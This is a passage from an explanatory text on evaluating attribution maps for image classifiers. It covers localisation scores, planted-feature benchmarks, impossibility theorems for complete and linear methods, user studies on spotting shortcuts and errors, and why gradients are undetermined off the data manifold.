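For ordinary photographs, researchers often use an outline of the object, drawn by a person, as a substitute for a known relevant region. In the pointing game, as *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* describes it, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy (RRA) considers more of the map. If the mask $G$ contains $K$ pixels, and $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, then

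$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

A map that ranks every pixel of the object above every pixel of the background gets an RRA of 1. A random ranking gets, on average, the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so an RRA of 0.3 is no better than chance if the object fills 30% of the image.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used RRA to test whether larger networks give better maps. They trained or fine-tuned eleven networks on three two-class tasks. The networks ranged from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 302.8 million. They applied five attribution methods to these networks: the gradient, IG, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP (which is related to IG and averages over several baselines and noisy inputs) and Feature Permutation (which shuffles patches between images).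 The table gives the lowest and highest averages across all networks and methods. AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one.

| Dataset | Average share of image in mask | RRA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
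| Pneumothorax chest X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 | 0.77 to 0.87 |

Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes within the same family, using RRA and a second score that also accounts for the signs of the attributions. The largest network was significantly better in 11. In 31, there was a significant difference but a smaller network did as well or better, and in the other 48 there was no significant difference. Pretraining on a large dataset didn't consistently help either. It improved the score in 15 of 60 comparisons, and in another 15 there was a significant difference but no improvement from pretraining.

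These results are less surprising given that many of the maps were barely better than a random ranking, which left little quality for size to improve. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), scores may also be low because some maps are coarse. The average mask has 709 pixels, while one cell of Grad-CAM's grid in a ResNet covers 1,024.

A low score may also mean that the network uses something outside the mask, as in the example of the butterfly and the leaf. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it, a map that correctly marks the tube gets a low RRA score. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that their networks may use cues outside the annotated regions, but the score cannot confirm this. A high score on photographs of pets may only mean that the map marks prominent objects.

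### Benchmarks with planted features

A mask is much closer to ground truth if the background contains no information about the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes do not predict the shape, so the paper treats any attribution to the background as an error. This is reasonable, but the mask still isn't exact. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a correct map would then leave most of the triangle dark. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, the network also has to use the area inside the circle, which shows only background when the circle is empty.

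Suppressor variables cause a deeper problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses two benchmarks designed with them in mind. One adds artificial lesions to brain scans. The other, XAI-TRIS, has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a *Tetris* shape and background noise. The shape's pixels are the ground truth. But a network can use noise next to the shape to cancel noise on top of it, just as the linear model subtracted $x_2$. A map that marks this outside noise counts as wrong, although it correctly describes the network.

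Whether a map that highlights a suppressor should count as wrong depends on what the map is meant to explain. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence a given model's prediction. Someone studying lesions may want to see the features that determine the label, but someone checking a classifier for shortcuts needs to see the ones that influence its predictions, and would be misled by a map that leaves out a suppressor.

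Even without suppressors, the region known to be relevant can differ from what a network uses, because several networks can be equally accurate and use different features. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that ground truth derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only when combined with handcrafted models, whose behaviour the experimenter sets directly. However, a handcrafted model may have little in common with the trained networks that people want to explain.

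Interventions offer a way to keep the trained network. FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues, consists of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings, and certain parts determine the class. The experimenter removes one part $S_j$ cleanly from the picture and takes the change in the network's output as the part's true importance:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine attribution methods and found significant limitations in them.

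Because the formula uses the network's own output, it gives credit to a shortcut if the network relies on one. Removing parts cleanly also avoids the grey holes that ordinary deletion tests leave in the image. But the formula still measures comprehensiveness one part at a time. For the classifier that needs only one of a dog's two ears, each ear would have a "true" importance of zero, and a method that divided the credit between them would score lower. Knowing exactly how a model works does not determine how to divide a joint effect among the parts. This problem does not arise in BlockMNIST when one compares whole blocks, because the digit alone determines the class.

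## What a user can conclude from an attribution map

A radiologist looking at a heatmap over a chest X-ray usually wants to know whether the prediction would change without the hospital's tag in the corner, whether the classifier has learned to rely on such tags, or whether it is wrong about this patient. We can judge a map by whether people answer such questions better with it than without it. Part of the evidence is mathematical and shows that some scores lack the information needed to answer them, however skilled the user is. The rest comes from experiments with people.

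### Equal scores, opposite slopes

Two models with a single input show the mathematical problem:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1. Integrated Gradients (IG) scores add up to the change in output, so the single input's score is 1 for both models. But the slope at 1 is 1 for $f$ and $4 - 6 = -2$ for $g$. If the input rises to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1 and the output of $g$ falls to 0.77. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether raising the input would raise or lower the output.

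The output can also be sensitive to an input whose score is 0. Let $h(x) = 1 - x/4$ for $x \le 0.8$ and $h(x) = x$ for $x > 0.8$. The score is 0 because $h(0) = h(1) = 1$, but $h$ is identical to $f$ near $x = 1$.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen with every attribution method that is complete and linear. They define completeness for a baseline distribution $\mu$, which may be a single image or the whole training set. The scores $\Phi_j$ must satisfy

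$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score the method would give it if $f_j$ were the whole model. IG is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different sets of the other features. The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, because they are not complete.

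The proof concerns a user who asks what happens when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. It requires the baseline distribution to have some probability outside that range, as a black baseline does for any bright pixel. It also requires that, for any chosen behavior within the range, some of the possible models behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

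Any score $\phi$ for feature $j$ is compatible with any behaviour near $x$. For any choice of the two, we can build a model that uses only feature $j$, behaves as chosen near $x$, and changes outside the range so that its average output over the baseline is $f(x) - \phi$. By linearity, each unused feature gets the score of a constant function, which is zero by completeness. Feature $j$ must then get the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the average baseline output, which is $\phi$. The function $h$ is an example with $\phi = 0$.

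### No better than a coin

Bilodeau and colleagues state their main result in terms of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis might be that brightening a pixel raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers the output. A test is any rule that takes the map and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, over all models for which the alternative is true. For any complete and linear method, under the two conditions,

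$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the map and rejects at random with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$, which sum to 1. No rule based on the map can achieve a higher sum, because some pair of models has the same map but different answers to the question.

This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models behind it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they proved that the sign of the score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time if the baseline average of $x^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1.

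They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They used the attributions to infer whether raising or lowering a feature increased the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method was close to random guessing.

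The image results are weaker evidence against attribution maps than they first appear, because few users need to know what happens when one pixel gets 10% brighter. A map that doesn't predict this could still show roughly what would happen if someone covered the snow behind a wolf. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, so a high total Integrated Gradients (IG) score for the snow doesn't guarantee anything about how a particular change to the snow would affect the classifier's output.

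### Questions that remain answerable

The gradient shows whether a very small increase in a feature raises or lowers the model's output. In the example, the gradient is 1 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a test based on the gradient has perfect specificity and sensitivity if the range of changes is small enough. The required range depends on the model, and it may be too small to be of interest in a network whose slope changes abruptly. If the model is known to be linear, any of these methods reveals its behaviour exactly.

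For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. If the user can say which change matters, such as painting over a watermark, one extra run gives the classifier's response. The altered image may be unlike the training data, as in a deletion test, so the cause of the response can still be unclear. Finding out whether any change within some range would matter is harder. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying random changes, which works if there is a limit on how fast the output can vary. Suppose the output changes by at most as much as the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output from changes of up to 5% in a pixel. By their formula, five runs detect it with 92% probability for a single pixel, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a watermark of ten pixels takes about 20,000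 runs for a probability above 90%.

An attribution map can therefore only suggest what to change first. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the suggestion will be good, but testing a bad one takes only one run.

### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) concerns a different inference, from one trained model to others like it. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's own importance scores, stable if it stays the same after retraining with a different random seed, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. "Complete" here does not mean that scores add up to a change in output.

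Suppose features $j$ and $k$ carry much the same information, and one trained model relies more on $j$ while an equally good one relies more on $k$. A stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete one has to put either $j$ or $k$ first, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is unfaithful to one of the models. The proof depends on the assumption that such pairs of models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It holds in their setting because all the features in a group are equally correlated and chance decides which of them a model relies on most. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

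One study found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its proposed remedy is to average the importance scores of at least 25 models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves ties between interchangeable features.

The theorem seems well suited to images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but its scores are global, meaning that each summarises a feature's importance over a whole dataset. One pixel position may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so a global ranking of pixels makes sense mainly for aligned images such as centred digits. The argument also works for a single image. If one network recognises a dog by its left ear and an equally accurate one by its right, no single map can rank the ears correctly for both. Caraker and colleagues' formulas for the size of the effect, though, depend on the type of model, and the most detailed are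 for boosted decision trees.

Retraining a network can change its attribution maps. Someone debugging one network wants the map to change when the network does. But someone who wants to learn from the map where a disease shows up in X-rays should compare the maps of several retrained networks before drawing a conclusion.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

Attribution maps showed that the wolf classifier relied on snow, which suggested that maps are good tools for finding shortcuts, but the researchers already knew about the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps also help people who don't know what to look for.

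Researchers took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class it was planted in. For comparison, they used normal networks for which this figure was below 10%.

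The table shows how closely maps of tagged images matched a map that marks only the tag. The measure is SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
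| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it. On dog photographs, however, they mark it almost as clearly when the network ignores it, and the gradient marks it more clearly when the network ignores it than when the network uses it. A highlighted tag is therefore almost no evidence of a shortcut on a dog photograph, but it is some evidence on a hand X-ray. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

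A user who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the two kinds of network (similarity 0.64 to 0.75). The other methods' maps were less similar (0.32 to 0.42), but a user with only one network cannot make this comparison, and a difference between two maps may have nothing to do with the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation.

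A shortcut in a fixed place may be easier to notice. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on images in which one class had a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98% on marked test images and 63% on clean ones. The Grad-CAM map peaked in that corner for 100% of the marked images and 92% of the clean ones, and the gradient map did so for 96% and 56%. The maps for a network trained without the marker rarely peaked there. Someone who looked through many maps might well wonder why they kept highlighting an empty corner, even without having seen the marker.

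Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only predictions, and the researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals. For the network with the shortcut, the median rating was 3 with maps and 4 without, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps apparently made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The only group that rejected it (median 2) had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

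Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if the user computes them for images that contain the signal and for the class it is supposed to indicate. Given the normal networks' scores, it would also be wise to remove the signal and see whether the prediction changes.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new image, including when the output is wrong. Researchers call this simulatability. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that this differs from naming the right class, because a person can recognise a bird and still fail to foresee that the classifier will misclassify it.

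In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution maps help people predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its output for seven new images without maps, so that a map could not give away the answer. One group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier.

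There were three tasks. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background. Another distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which most people can't do. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images shown were its mistakes. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied the images without maps:

| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
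|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, the groups with Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad maps did significantly better than the group without maps. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. For leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG helped significantly. For foxes, no method helped. The type of map accounted for about 9% of the variance in the husky and wolf task and 4% in the leaf task ($\eta^2 = 0.089$ and $0.042$).

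This is probably the best evidence that attribution maps can teach people something about a classifier. The gains can't come from extra attention to the images, because maps that didn't depend on the classifier didn't help. The husky result also fits better with the optimistic view of shortcuts than with Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. But Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to trust a classifier, whereas Colin and colleagues asked theirs to find a rule that predicts outputs. That rule concerned the background, which fills much of the picture.

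Methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when people need to know what the classifier responds to in a region, not only where the region is. For example, a map that highlights a fox's ear does not show whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. The correlation was strong, but it rests on three tasks that also differ in other ways.

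### Noticing the classifier's mistakes

Doctors who get a prediction with a heatmap mostly need to know whether the prediction is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge this, with 950 participants in 19 studies that each covered one explanation method and one task. When participants saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

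In a harder task, participants saw four candidate classes without names, each with its map. They had to pick the correct class and also the class that the classifier had chosen. Guessing would give 25%. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Images | What participants had to pick | Accuracy when the classifier was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | The correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
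| Birds | The classifier's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | The correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | The classifier's choice | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the bird classifier was wrong, people could often tell which class it had predicted but not which class was correct. This is what a faithful map should produce, because it shows the evidence for the classifier's prediction. If the prediction is wrong, that evidence may still convince the user, so an accurate map can make people worse at catching errors.

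Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included two comparisons that such studies often omit. They showed 320 lay people a classifier's label and confidence and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the region that most supports the class). Others saw the output of a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier, and a further group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

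On ordinary ImageNet photographs, an automatic rule that accepts labels above a confidence threshold made the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people given heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. Heatmaps that ignored the classifier raised accuracy about as much as the real attribution maps, so the gain seems to have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the classifier's reasons.

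With dog breeds, people who had the confidence score, with or without a heatmap, did worse than the automatic rule, which was right 81.1% of the time. Showing people similar training images raised their accuracy to 82.9%. Nguyen and colleagues note that the heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body without pinpointing a distinguishing feature, a problem that also arose with the foxes. Eleven experts did the ImageNet task with both ordinary images and adversarial ones, which contain small changes that make the classifier fail. The five with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six with similar training images 76.7%, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

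*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found similarly mixed results. Some studies found that saliency maps improved performance, more found no effect, and it was not uncommon for maps to make performance worse. Maps tended to make people agree with the AI even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain.

More recent medical studies have not changed this conclusion much. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested without human readers whether the maps contain any information about errors beyond the classifier's confidence. They trained two networks at one hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each network across that hospital and two other sites. For every map, they measured how strongly the attribution was concentrated in the relevant part of the chest.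 Adding this measure to an error detector based on confidence never raised the area under its curve by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, concentrated maps were associated with correct predictions at one hospital and with errors at another, so the measure made the detector worse when it was moved between hospitals. A doctor might notice something that this measure misses, but these data do not support the common advice to distrust a prediction when the map is outside the relevant anatomy.

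Following that advice can also lead people to reject correct predictions. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that the system correctly classified as malignant. Seven of eight doctors thought the heatmap focused on the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of a benign tumour. This is one case, picked as an example of disagreement, so it shows the problem can occur but not how often.

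*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) provides weak evidence that saliency maps improve experts' accuracy. Experts given explanations in terms of named concepts were right 75% of the time, and those also given saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time. The sample was small and the one-tailed p-value was 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

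### Building the evaluation around the decision

One lesson that researchers have drawn is to specify the user's decision before choosing an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to do this. It compares the best expected result that one could get from people's unaided judgements, $R(A)$, with the best result from those judgements and the explanation together, $R(A \cup Z)$. If the difference

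$$R(A \cup Z) - R(A)$$

is close to zero, the explanation contains almost nothing useful that people don't already know, and no training or better display will make it help. The paper applied this to two earlier experiments with text. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the explanations improved their decisions. In the other, they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they could see for themselves. Researchers can estimate people's unaided performance in a pilot study and then choose the explanation that adds most to it. The same reasoning may explain why a heatmap over a dog's body is no help to someone who can already see the dog.

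Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, start from the user's question. They distinguish between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". The texture of the fur may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so one map can't answer all three questions. For questions that compare two classes, they black out the highlighted pixels and measure how the gap between the two probabilities changes. A user who asks why the classifier chose one fox over another would get a better answer from such a comparison than from a map for a single class. But the measure tests how the classifier responds to black patches, and it doesn't show whether people would do better with these maps.

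Studies with people cost less than many researchers assume. One of Kim and colleagues' Grad-CAM studies cost $70 for 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method on one task. Some researchers have tried to avoid even this cost by having language models predict the classifier's output instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation was useful.

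Satisfaction ratings are another easy substitute for testing whether maps improve users' decisions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. But participants in Kim and colleagues' study believed two thirds of the bird classifier's wrong predictions, so a map that increases trust may make users' decisions worse.

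## Why correct predictions do not fix the gradient

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that two models can have the same attribution score but respond in opposite ways to changes in the input. Conversely, two classifiers can give the same output for every realistic image but have different gradients, and therefore different attribution maps.

### Three classifiers that agree on the data

Suppose that images have only two pixels, and that the two are equally bright in every real image. All the data then lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Compare three linear scores for the same class:

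$$S_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad S_B = 2x_1, \qquad S_C = 5x_1 - 3x_2$$

At any data point $(t, t)$, all three equal $2t$. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, and here the three differ:

| Score | Gradient | Part along the line | Part at right angles to the line | Output at $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_A$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 1 |
| $S_B$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 2 |
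| $S_C$ | $(5, -3)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(4, -4)$ | 5 |

Going by the gradients, both pixels matter equally to $S_A$, only the first matters to $S_B$, and brightening the second lowers $S_C$. Contributions differ in the same way, because at $(1, 1)$ Input × Gradient and IG with a black baseline both return the weights. The weights sum to 2 in each case, as completeness requires.

Each gradient correctly describes its own classifier, as the outputs at $(1, 0)$ show. But $(1, 0)$ is not a realistic image, and nothing in the data favors one output there over another.

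The projections are equal because the weights must add up to 2 for the output to be $2t$. Projecting a gradient $(w_1, w_2)$ onto the line gives $\tfrac{w_1 + w_2}{2}(1, 1)$, which is $(1, 1)$ for all three.

The same argument works on a curved manifold. Let $x(t)$ be a path that stays on the data manifold, such as a handwritten 3 that gradually becomes more slanted. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt} S\big(x(t)\big) = \nabla S\big(x(t)\big) \cdot x'(t).$$

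If two classifiers have the same output everywhere on the manifold, the left side is the same for both on every such path. Their gradients must therefore have the same component in every tangent direction. No path on the manifold runs at right angles to it, so the data do not constrain the rest of the gradient.

### How many directions the data leave open

In the two-pixel example, the data do not determine the gradient in one of the two directions. For real images, the proportion of undetermined directions is far higher. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of several image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. On a $k$-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^k$, so the growth rate gives an estimate of $k$.

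| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated dimension | Off-manifold directions, at the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 99.97% |

They checked the method on artificial dog pictures from a generative model with ten adjustable numbers, and the estimates settled near ten. Other methods can produce very different estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to MNIST images of the digit 1 and got values from 7.9 to 84.7. Even at the highest estimate, 89% of the directions would be off the manifold.

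These open directions would do no harm if training set the gradient to zero in them, but whether it does depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent on a linear score changes the weights by multiples of the data points, and in the two-pixel example every data point is a multiple of $(1, 1)$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, training can only arrive at $(1, 1)$. Starting from $(4, -4)$, which also gives an output of 0 on all the data, training adds the same $(1, 1)$ and arrives at $(5, -3)$, whose off-manifold part, $(4, -4)$, is left over from the starting weights.

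Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that something similar happens in a small neural network. Their data lie on a flat $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, and only the first of the network's two layers is trained. If a fraction $a$ of the hidden units is active for an image, the off-manifold part of the gradient has a length of at least

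$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{2} \cdot \frac{d - k}{d}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-(d-k)/16}$ over the random starting weights. With half the units active and $k$ much smaller than $d$, the bound is about 0.5. It rises as the dimension of the data falls.

Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce this leftover. The penalty, known as weight decay, shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and fitting the data does not counteract this shrinkage in off-manifold directions. In linear models, weight decay removes the leftover completely. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that it confines the weights to combinations of data points, which would single out $(1, 1)$ here. Deep networks on curved manifolds have no such guarantee.

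### Projecting the map onto the tangent space

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) gave a general proof in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that classifiers can agree everywhere on the data manifold and still have very different explanation maps.

Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the tangent space and discard the rest. If two classifiers have the same logits on the manifold, their projected gradients there are identical. For Input × Gradient, Anders and colleagues project the gradient before multiplying it by the image. For IG, they project the gradient at every step of the path. In theory, each step needs the tangent space at that point, but the partly darkened images along the path may not lie on the manifold, so they use the tangent space at the original image throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead project the finished attribution.

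Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent space in two ways:

- For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they found the training images most similar to the one being explained and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. They chose 30 because it was enough to reconstruct the images well.
- For CIFAR-10, the most similar training images are often pictures of quite different things, so a surface through them says little about small realistic changes. They therefore trained an autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. The derivatives of the decoder show how the image changes as the code changes, and the directions of greatest change approximate the tangent space.

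They tested the projection on pairs of networks with nearly the same predictions but very different maps. In one Fashion-MNIST pair, the accuracies were 94.72% and 94.58%. After projection, the two networks' maps looked much alike. They were also considerably less noisy than the originals, as we would expect if much of the noise comes from components that training never determined. Projected maps were much harder to distort deliberately, though it was still possible.

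The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues describe ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

A more basic objection is that projection can hide which pixels a classifier uses. $S_B$ never uses the second pixel, yet its projected map gives both pixels the same score. Suppose the first pixel belongs to a hospital tag and the second to a tumour, and the two always appear together in the training data. The ordinary gradient shows that $S_B$ relies entirely on the tag, but the projected gradient hides this, and the classifier will fail at a hospital that doesn't use tags. Projection therefore suits someone who wants to know how the output varies over images like the training data, but not someone looking for a shortcut that might fail on other images. However, in the whole gradient of a deep network, a real shortcut may be hard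 to distinguish from the remaining effects of the starting weights.

### Adding one function to every logit

Projection guarantees the same map only if the two classifiers have the same logits on the data. Having the same probabilities is not enough, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to the logit of every class:

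$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax formula by $\exp g(x)$, which cancels. The probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same for every image, realistic or not. But each logit's gradient changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

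For instance, suppose a two-class network has the logit $x_1 + x_2$ for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Subtracting $x_1 + x_2$ from both logits gives 0 for "cat" and $-(x_1 + x_2)$ for "dog". Every prediction stays the same, but the gradient of the "cat" logit is now zero everywhere, and so is its projection.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. Ordinary training does not solve this problem. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes that there is no pressure to link logit shifts shared by all classes to the content of the image. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that such a shift can also brighten or dim parts of the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and related methods without changing any class probability.

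One solution is to explain the probability instead of the logit. Its gradient is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \,\big(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k\big),$$

and $\nabla g$ cancels in every difference. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same formula for Grad-CAM heatmaps, before the step that removes negative values. If a region supports a boxer as well as the cat next to it, subtracting the boxer's heatmap removes that region from the explanation of "cat".

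This gradient almost vanishes when the classifier is confident, which is the usual objection to using it. With $P_c = 0.999$, the other probabilities add up to only 0.001. *GAUGE* (2026) uses logits for a similar reason, to keep a confident prediction from hiding informative evidence. For a single image, though, the small probabilities shrink the whole map by a common factor and don't change the ranking of its pixels, so the problem mainly affects numerical precision and comparisons between images. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, especially for IG, because it uses gradients along a path and they are less likely to all be close to zero. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient only at the image itself.

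The difference between two logits avoids both problems. It equals $\log(P_c / P_k)$, so $g$ cancels, and its gradient does not vanish just because the classifier is confident. In the example, "cat" minus "dog" is $x_1 + x_2$ in both versions of the network. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which explains the predictions of language models, uses such differences when there is a natural alternative answer and otherwise subtracts the average logit.

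Logit differences and projection also complement each other, because together they isolate the part of the gradient that correct probabilities determine. If two networks assign the same probabilities to every image on the manifold, their logit differences agree there too, and so do the tangential parts of the gradients of those differences.

### Logits as a density of images

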